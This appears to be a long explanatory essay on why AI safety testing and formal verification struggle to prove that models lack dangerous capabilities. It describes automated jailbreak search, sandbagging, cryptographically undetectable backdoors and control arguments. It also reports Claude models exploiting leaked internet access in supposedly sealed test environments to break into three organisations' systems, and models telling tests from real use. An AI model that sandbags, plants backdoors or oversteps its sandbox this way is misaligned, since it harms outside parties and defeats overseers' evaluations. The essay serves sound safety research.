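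In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of building a red-teaming method that outperforms the combined contributions of the bounty's hundreds of participants. It compared its automated system with bounties that ran between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system found a better jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched the best submission in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic set the test and judged the result, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily its own safeguards fail, except perhaps to promote its red-teaming.

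The comparison changes how we should interpret the human testers' failures. If all eight questions had a serious jailbreak to find, the testers' q1 was about one in eight. Although 430 hours of searching sounds thorough, their failure on a question then favoured safety by only about 8 to 7.

A very large search can miss a failure that another method finds with far fewer requests. In a test of whether models reveal their hidden reasoning, human experts sent about 102,200 requests before they found the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. If the experts had stopped at 100,000, they could have reported a very large search that found no substantial leak.

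In a cybersecurity test, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on many tasks with little change. Outside experts also attacked particular tasks, and reported success on 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model that they tried. Anthropic accepted only two, because in the other nine the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations in the set, each within three and a half hours. This shows that the experts' failures on individual tasks weren't good evidence that the safeguards would hold. It doesn't prove that a universal jailbreak exists for those tasks, since a different attack may have worked on each.

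Human testers still found kinds of attack that Anvil missed. In the biological tests, Anthropic used Claude to sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 kinds. Both sides had found 30 of them, only humans had found 18, and only Anvil had found 6. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many species they have missed. Anvil found 30 of the humans' 48 kinds, or 62.5%. If the two searches were independent, Anvil's 36 kinds would be about the same share of the total, so there would be about 58 kinds, including four that nobody found. This estimate is probably too low, because both sides likely tried the obvious ideas first and Anthropic's researchers could give Anvil strategies to start from, which would make the overlap larger than independent searches would produce.

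A failed search can support a more modest claim about how much work an attacker has to do. On some cybersecurity tasks, Anvil needed up to 28 times as many messages with the safeguards on as with them off. In the tests for leaked reasoning, Anthropic counted how many requests it took before half of Anvil's sessions produced a substantial leak. For Claude Opus 5.5, an improved classifier raised this from 2,631 to 9,003. Developers can compare such figures across versions of a safeguard, but each figure applies to only one attacker. Anvil succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so a figure from this year's attacker will overstate how well the safeguard resists a stronger one next year.

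Outsiders can't easily copy Anvil with the public version of Claude. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of the sessions. Attackers could use a model without such safeguards, though a weaker model might find less.

Published defences have a poor record against attacks that adapt. Soopal and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used such attacks to get past 12 defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all fixed attacks in tests.

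### Arguing that a model is unable

Despite these problems, a developer sometimes has good grounds for saying that a model can't do something. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, sets out what an argument of this kind has to establish. A red team first lists the ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run but should reveal whether the model could carry out those plans. The developer has to support five claims:

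1. A model that fails the proxy tasks couldn't carry out the dangerous plans.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the model has.
4. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use.
5. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers and the model itself.

Evaluators can observe only that the model fails after fine-tuning. The other claims are generalisations, and the studies of sandbagging and red-teaming are relevant to several of them.

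A proxy task might be to answer more than half of a set of questions about developing biological weapons. A model that could guide someone through the whole process should manage this, so failing suggests that the model can't provide that guidance. But if the questions cover facts that the process doesn't require, a dangerous model could fail the task.

Developers can reduce this risk by choosing easier proxy tasks. If a proxy is so easy that any model capable of the dangerous task would pass it, the models that pass are an over-approximation of the dangerous ones, since they include all of them and some harmless ones. Failing an easy task is therefore stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one, but passing it may be a false alarm.

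Experiments with password-locked models provide fairly good evidence that fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, at least when the evaluators have good demonstrations and train on the right task. *Safety Cases* lists reasons why fine-tuning might still fail. The model may be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't use, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the examples may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training. The paper says researchers don't yet understand these conditions well. The 50 examples that failed to unlock Soopal and colleagues' model illustrate one way the data can be unsuitable.

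A model can also change after the evaluation. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can train it further and nobody can recall it. By contrast, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can keep testing it and withdraw it if necessary.

The claim about the red team's skill looks weakest given Anthropic's results, in which hundreds of paid testers did worse than an automated system that didn't exist a year earlier. Developers who argue that their red team matches real attackers now have to consider attackers with similar systems, as well as scaffolds and prompting techniques that nobody has invented yet.

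*Safety Cases* recommends dealing with such uncertainty through a margin of safety. The developer shows that a model fails at much easier versions of a dangerous task, rather than that it narrowly fails at the task itself. For example, if a model can't find the weaknesses in a simple program even with hints, better tools would have to improve it enormously before it could attack a company's network by itself. The margin has to be larger than any plausible improvement, and the jump from 75 to 118 completed tasks between two of Anthropic's systems suggests that such improvements can be large.

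A margin of safety is meaningful only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the model. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what we should think of a chess program that can beat a world champion but loses to an amateur. A model with such gaps might fail the easy version of a task and succeed at the dangerous one. Burden recommends that evaluators find out which features of a task make it hard for a system, and describe the system's ability in terms of those features. For a program that solves mazes, "reliably solves mazes up to this size" predicts more than "solved 80% of the test mazes", because the percentage depends on which mazes the test included.

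The argument is strongest for weak models. Few people would dispute that GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, could not cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* rates the argument's prospects as poor for very capable models, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Some models already have such abilities in cybersecurity, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed when it took over AISI's hardest test network.

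A developer can then argue that the model's safeguards prevent the harm, although the model itself could cause it. *Safety Cases* calls this a control argument. It requires the same five claims, but the proxy tasks now include attempts to get past the safeguards. The developer also has to keep the weights secret, since a thief could run the model without safeguards. The red team knows how the safeguards work, can practise against them freely and can use AI models to help. Anvil had these advantages, which is a reason to trust its failures to get past safeguards more than those of outside testers, though it has reported few so far.

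### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

For some hidden flaws, q1 is practically zero no matter who searches. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this for some backdoors, under standard cryptographic assumptions. A backdoor is a deliberate change that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger.

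Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the owner of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A dishonest developer adds a signature check to a model. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever output the developer wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before.

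A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. If forging is infeasible, every feasible search has almost exactly the same chance of success on both models. By Kaur's formula, a failed search then provides almost no evidence that the model is unaltered, however long the search took.

Someone who can inspect the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which the developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can distinguish the altered model from one trained honestly, even with a full description of the network and its training data. They prove this for certain simple networks, and the proof doesn't extend to large language models.

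The signature construction assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction that resists inspection also assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Here, "infeasible" and "hard" mean that no algorithm can do the job in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

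Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was a widely held assumption about the minimum time needed to solve a basic logic problem. Its refutation doesn't undermine the backdoor theorems. The new algorithm is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but it can still take longer than any fixed power of the problem's size, and the theorems need only that much difficulty. Breaking one particular signature scheme wouldn't refute them either, because the developer could choose another. The theorems' assumptions remain unproved, and a proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, a major open problem in computer science.

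The theorems show that a dishonest developer could plant such a backdoor, but give no reason to think that one would arise by accident in ordinary training. They also concern detection, and developers can sometimes disarm a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input, which can spoil a trigger that depends on exact values while leaving most ordinary answers unchanged. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers address sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on the evaluation task before measuring its ability, without first determining whether it was holding back.

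## Can anything be proved about every behaviour of a model?

A proof that covered every input would rule out even failures that no search could find. Researchers can produce such proofs for small neural networks and, increasingly, for ordinary software. Nobody has proved that a frontier language model never gives a harmful answer, because such models are far too large for current methods and nobody can define "harmful" precisely enough to prove this.

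### Following a range of inputs through a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. Verification researchers work mostly with relu, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny network with one input, two relu neurons and one output:

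```
a := relu(x)
b := relu(−x)
y := a + b
```

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to know how large y can get. She works out a range for each step instead of trying values of x. Both a and b must lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. Researchers call this interval bound propagation.

The range is correct but too wide. Whenever a is positive b is 0, and the other way round, so y never exceeds 1. The method misses this because it treats a and b as if they varied independently. Its range is an over-approximation, which is enough to settle some claims about y and not others:

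| Claim | What the range 0 to 2 shows | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| y is at most 2.5 | Proved | True |
| y is at most 1.5 | Nothing | True |
| y is at most 0.5 | Nothing | False |

She can prove the second claim by splitting the input at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y again lies between 0 and 1. She can prove the third claim with a single example, x = 1, which gives y = 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" when they over-approximate severely, but adds that they work well in practice.

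Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe one called CROWN, which encloses each neuron's output between straight lines. On this network, the upper line for a is (x + 1)/2 and the one for b is (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

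The x cancels, so CROWN finds the true maximum without splitting anything. Its lines are also loose in places. At x = 0, the first line allows a to be as high as 0.5, when a is actually 0. In a deep network, any looseness compounds. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's bounds with plain intervals in parts of a network, the final bounds moved by up to 6 with four layers and by 750 or more with six layers.

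If the bounds are too loose to decide a claim, a verifier can return "unknown" or split the problem into smaller ones and try again, as SMASH did with regions of program states. Researchers call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it would always reach a definite answer this way.

### How long an exact answer can take

Deciding whether a relu network has an input that breaks a given rule can take a very long time, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that found violations quickly for every network would also quickly solve every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with four neurons in each layer.

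A network can be hard to verify because it can encode a logic puzzle. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether someone can make each of a list of variables true or false so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition looks like "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

relu(r − p − q)

outputs 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can add the term v − relu(2v − 1) for each variable v, which is zero only when v is 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms can reach 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that can always tell whether the output can reach 0 can therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

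*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a network safe is coNP-hard, even for one hidden layer and one output. In exact verification, any input that makes a network break its rule is a short proof of the failure. But some safe networks have no short proof of their safety, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are the same, and most researchers believe they are different.

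Authors often go further and say that exact verification must take exponential time in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, for instance, infer from NP-completeness that a complete verifier needs a worst-case exponential search. NP-completeness alone doesn't imply this. The usual extra premise was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI models refuted it in October 2026. One of the two refutations is in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where n is the number of variables and o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

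*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) used the hypothesis to argue that the most naive exact method is essentially the best possible. That method divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves like a straight line or flat plane, and checks each region. The premise of this argument no longer holds, though some of the paper's other hardness results rest on different assumptions.

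No verifier has become faster as a result. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. If P and NP differ, as most researchers still expect, no exact verifier can be fast (polynomial-time) on every network. Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a similar assumption, adding a little random noise to the weights would not change this.

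The backdoors built from digital signatures also suggest that no verifier can be both fast and exact on every network. Such a verifier could compare the altered network with the original and return an input on which they differ. That input would contain a forged signature, so the verifier would break the signature scheme.

### What verifiers proved in 2026

Worst cases say little about the networks that people actually train, and an annual competition provides better evidence about those. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools did on problems like these:

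| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys ten rules |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly |

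The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 claims and refuted 1,182, leaving about 6% unsettled. Its success rate on other networks could be much higher or lower, because the people who proposed the problems chose them and their time limits to make the task hard but not hopeless.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no answers marked wrong. Its developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write it over two months.

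As in the software verification competition, a wrong answer loses far more points than a right one gains, here 150 against 10. Yet the organisers usually don't know the right answers. They check every counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. A wrong proof can therefore still earn points. Two sets of problems are included to catch some of these errors. One consists of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require checkable proofs as well.

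One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches near the extremes and reports a claim as true if the outputs it has found stay within the claimed limit. This under-approximates the range of possible outputs, and SobolBox's developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

The proofs also cover networks far smaller than large language models. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about nine million times as many as those vision transformers. The transformers are also weak models, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on a standard set of small images. Memory alone is an obstacle. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, verifying a layer with 4 gigabytes of weights took about 27 gigabytes of memory.

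Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a state-of-the-art network of this kind that labels 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could prove that the network would still give the correct label after any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. At 8/255, a similar network labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove the equivalent result for only 35%.

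A verifier that could handle a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would still need a suitable set of inputs to prove something about. Most of the competition's claims concern small regions, such as the slightly altered versions of one photograph. For text, one might want to cover every prompt up to some length, but with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every prompt in the set. The set needs a structure the verifier can exploit, such as "all prompts that match this pattern". The paper also considers limiting how sharply a model's output may change with its input, but argues that this would handicap the model because some tasks require it to react strongly to small differences.

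### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that runs on a computer, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers and computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Suppose a network computes

relu(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

and sounds an alarm when the result is above 0.5. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can prove that the alarm sounds at x = 1. On the computer, the result is 0 and the alarm stays silent.

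The problem also occurs in realistic networks, though they rarely contain anything so extreme. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found changed images that fooled image classifiers even though a complete verifier had certified them as robust to such changes.

The competition has also had trouble with rounding. Its organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules of a problem by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the stated conditions exactly. If its output breaks the limit only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it keeps its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since their reference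 computation rounds too.

O'Hearn's principle of agreement, that nobody can find a counterexample to something already proved, assumes that the proof and the counterexample concern the same program. Here the proof is about an idealised network, while a counterexample would come from the network that actually runs, which rounds its calculations. Some verifiers account for this rounding, including PyRAT, though only when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

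### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty in exchange for scale. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier. They add random noise to a picture many times, let the classifier label each noisy copy, and return the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

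R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is 0.32.

A sample normally supports claims only about the distribution it came from, but this one covers every nearby picture, including pictures an attacker chooses. This is possible because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so a label that is very common among the copies of one can't be rare among the copies of the other. Only the value of p comes from sampling. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of overestimating it, which makes the result a probabilistic certificate. They didn't need to look inside the network, so they could certify a large classifier. On ImageNet, a standard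 collection of photographs, it gave 49% of pictures a correct answer that was certified not to change under any alteration shorter than 0.5.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and it doesn't cover larger changes. It also doesn't carry over directly to text, because you can't add bell-curve noise to a word.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, give a guarantee against one kind of attack, in which someone adds a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request. Their method deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, no added ending within the limit can get it through. The method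 also causes more false alarms, because a harmless prompt may have a shortened version that looks harmful. If an attacker rewords the request instead of adding to it, the only protection is the ordinary filter.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A third approach is to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and base the proof on that. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows too quickly for this to be practical with longer lists.

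These transformers attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Someone who knows this can calculate the most attention a smaller number could draw away from a larger one, and how much that could harm the output. This takes far fewer steps than trying every list, and it gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 variants of such proofs and applied them to 151 models. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, and a more faithful understanding of the model gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the many small effects that the explanation left out. Each looks like noise, but a proof has to allow for the sum of their worst cases.

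The link between explanations and proofs also provides a way to test explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied small networks that perform an abstract kind of multiplication. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from previously published explanations, but they could from their own. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about what a network does on one input and certifies them for a small region around that input, and it aims to do this for models as large as GPT-2. In a very small language model, two parts looked identical when the region allowed equal variation in every direction, but they could be distinguished when the region was fitted to sets of paraphrased sentences.

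These results concern how GPT-2, a model from 2019, works near particular inputs. Nobody has an explanation of a frontier model complete enough to support a proof about all its answers.

### Why "harmful" resists a formal definition

More computing power wouldn't remove the need to specify what to prove. A verifier needs a rule that sorts outputs into allowed and forbidden without human judgement. For ACAS Xu, such rules can be limits on a few numbers. For a chatbot, the same paragraph may be a warning about a scam in one conversation and a template for the scam in another. Whether instructions are dangerous can depend on whether they work, which is a fact about chemistry or networks, not about the text. Someone can also ask ten innocent-looking questions and combine the answers into something dangerous, so a rule applied to one answer at a time may allow them all.

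Researchers therefore replace the meaning of a text with something they can measure. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers convert each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, then draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then proves that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But parts of the box may not correspond to any sentence, and an unanticipated rewording may fall outside it. The proof also does not cover the much larger language model that converts sentences into numbers.

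Another option is to define harmful answers as those a trained classifier flags, and prove that the model never writes one. This would be a real guarantee, but it wouldn't rule out harmful answers that the classifier misses. A developer who trained a model until the proof succeeded might even teach it to write those answers.

Ordinary software has a milder version of the same problem. A crash is almost always unwanted, so a tool can look for crashes without knowing what a program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that run normally but break implicit rules about how they should work, and notes that automated tools rarely detect such bugs. For example, a shop's website might let a customer use the same voucher twice without crashing. The owner could write a rule about vouchers once someone pointed out the problem, but a developer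 trying to spell out "never help anyone do serious harm" would not know when the rule covered every case.

### Guarantees about the software around a model

Some useful guarantees don't require a definition of harm or any understanding of the model. The simplest over-approximation of a language model is that it may output any text. An engineer can start from that assumption and prove properties of the software that receives the text.

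Suppose an AI assistant can look up customer records and issue refunds. Its database account can read records but not delete them, and the payment system caps total refunds at £100 a day. If both controls work as intended, the assistant cannot delete records or refund more than £3,000 in a 30-day month, whatever the model writes. These limits hold even against new jailbreaks and undetectable backdoors, and they still hold if the developer replaces the model.

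The guarantee covers only the actions it mentions. The assistant could still give every refund to a fraudster, or tell one customer another's address, because its permissions allow it to read addresses and send messages. Engineers can tighten the permissions, but an assistant that can't send messages isn't much use. Permissions therefore work better against harms that need a particular action, such as moving money, than against harms that come from revealing information.

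Permissions and isolation (keeping a program away from other systems) also depend on software that may have bugs, and a model that is good at finding bugs may find them. Proving such software correct used to take a huge amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its proof, completed in 2009, took roughly 20 person-years for about 9,000 lines of code.

AI has greatly reduced the effort these proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications,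 and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof checker that Mizzle also uses. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The 180 million lines of proof are too many for a person to read, but Rocq checks them and rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still have to examine the statement that Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the statement's limits. The proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test calls a library, and they show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. They don't show that a library gives the right answer, which for most of these libraries would need a much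 longer specification.

The proofs are also about a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. A compiler produces different instructions for the x86 processors in most servers, so a proof about a program's RISC-V version doesn't cover its x86 version. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about the behaviour of a complete x86 program running on Linux, and believes it is the first of its kind to be published. People working with frontier models produced the proof. It is about the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

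A proof about software can also fail because someone sets up the software differently from what the proof assumes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that a misconfiguration had left internet access in test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, and that Claude models had used it to break into the real systems of three organisations. No proof that assumed the environments were isolated could have prevented this.

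### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend guarantees from software to what an AI system does in the world. They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model

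Advocates of proof argue that testing is too weak because a single missed failure could be catastrophic as AI systems become more capable. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants don't rely on having seen no accidents so far. Under the proposal, a powerful, untrusted AI could produce a plan or a simple control program together with a proof that the plan or program is safe. A small, trusted checker could then examine the proof, so nobody would need to understand a huge neural network. The guarantee could be probabilistic, showing only that the chance of breaking the specification is below some limit.

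Electricity grids show how this could work. One set of networks in the 2026 competition predicts how much power each generator should supply. The specification is a set of physical limits, such as the maximum flow on each line, and the verifier must prove that the prediction never exceeds them by more than a set tolerance. People can state all of this in equations. Even here, the problem's proposers admit that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws.

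This kind of gap is central to Andrew Dickson's objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about symbols, so they can give strong guarantees about a program but only approximate ones about the physical world. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases or mass manipulation, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail or measure precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will help much with this before the dangers arrive. Finally, anyone with a copy of a program can check a proof about it, but relying on a proof about a physical machine requires someone to keep inspecting the machine.

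Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be detailed. A proof based on it still holds if the model allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for much that couldn't. Interval bounds are valid for the same reason, and they have the same drawback. A model of human biology loose enough to be certainly correct would probably allow for almost any substance being dangerous, and the verifier then couldn't approve anything.

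Dickson's doubt about AI assistance looks weaker after 2026, at least for software. Two years after he wrote, Claude was proving properties of more than a hundred libraries that weren't designed for proofs. His objection about modelling the world is unaffected, because proving things faster doesn't give us a better description of the immune system. For a machine that makes DNA to order, it is probably feasible to prove that the software rejects every sequence on a list of known dangers, but proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would need a theory of biology that doesn't exist.

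## How do safety policies decide when absence cannot be proved?

Nobody can prove that a frontier model lacks every dangerous capability, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. A policy can settle doubtful cases in advance by requiring added safeguards only once someone has shown that the model has a dangerous capability, or by requiring them unless someone has ruled the capability out.

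The two rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, such as when a model does well on some biology tests and badly on others, and experts disagree about what this means. The first rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. One good example can meet that burden, but if nobody meets it, the developer releases the model with ordinary protections and may miss a danger. The second rule puts the burden on the developer, who needs something close to a guarantee that the model is not dangerous to avoid the rule's requirements. This risks a needless delay or safeguard.

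The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

### How much evidence a release needs

Kaur uses decision theory to calculate how strong the evidence for safety must be. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed danger. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a needless delay. Releasing is the better choice if the first figure is no larger than the second. If L is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless delay, this means

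p / (1 − p) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, for "dangerous" against "safe". So the developer should release the model only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Suppose a regulator considers missing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and, before testing, thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. To justify release, a test result must then be at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for a dangerous one. After such a result, the probability that the model is dangerous is at most 1 in 101.

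This is the 100-to-1 standard in Kaur's table of sample sizes. Meeting it takes 915 clean answers at a harm rate of 1% and about a hundred times as many at 0.01%. A skilled search can meet it much faster. If the search succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, two independent failed searches favour safety by 81 to 1, just short of the standard. A third raises the ratio to 729 to 1.

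The prior odds matter as much as L. If the regulator starts with a 10% probability of danger instead of 50%, the result has to favour safety by only about 11 to 1, which takes 478 clean answers at the 1% rate. If the prior odds of danger are 1 to 100, the threshold is 1, and the regulator can approve the model without testing it. Two people who agree about every test result can therefore disagree about whether to release the model, and a developer who is already confident enough that it is safe will find almost any evidence sufficient.

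By the same formula, a developer who follows the first rule, adding protections only when the model is at least 95% likely to be dangerous, treats a needless delay as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. That might be reasonable if the danger is rude answers, but few people would defend it for biological weapons.

L depends on what the developer would do instead of an ordinary release. An extra filter costs much less than a year's delay. If it also prevents most of the harm, it can be worth adding even when the probability of danger is far too low to justify the delay.

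### Claude Opus 4 and a capability nobody had ruled out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) clearly followed the second rule. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To keep a notably more capable model under ordinary protections, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If Anthropic was "unable to make the required showing", it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

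The showing had four parts. Anthropic had to:

- make a compelling case that it had found the most likely and serious ways someone could misuse the model
- run tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that faults in the tests did not explain the results
- try to bring out those skills with the resources of a realistic attacker, using a version of the model without safety training
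- forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests

Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, so a model that scored low enough could stay under ordinary protections. When it changed the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models low, but such gaps make a low score weak evidence that a capability is absent.

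The rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) contains several kinds of claim about the model and its safeguards:

| Wording | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "clearly superior performance on key RSP evaluations" | Comparison with an earlier model | Comparable tests showing no such gap |
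| "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" | The state of the evidence | An adequate argument, already available, that the need was absent |
| The model does not require the next level, ASL-4 | Absence of a greater capability | One demonstration of that capability |
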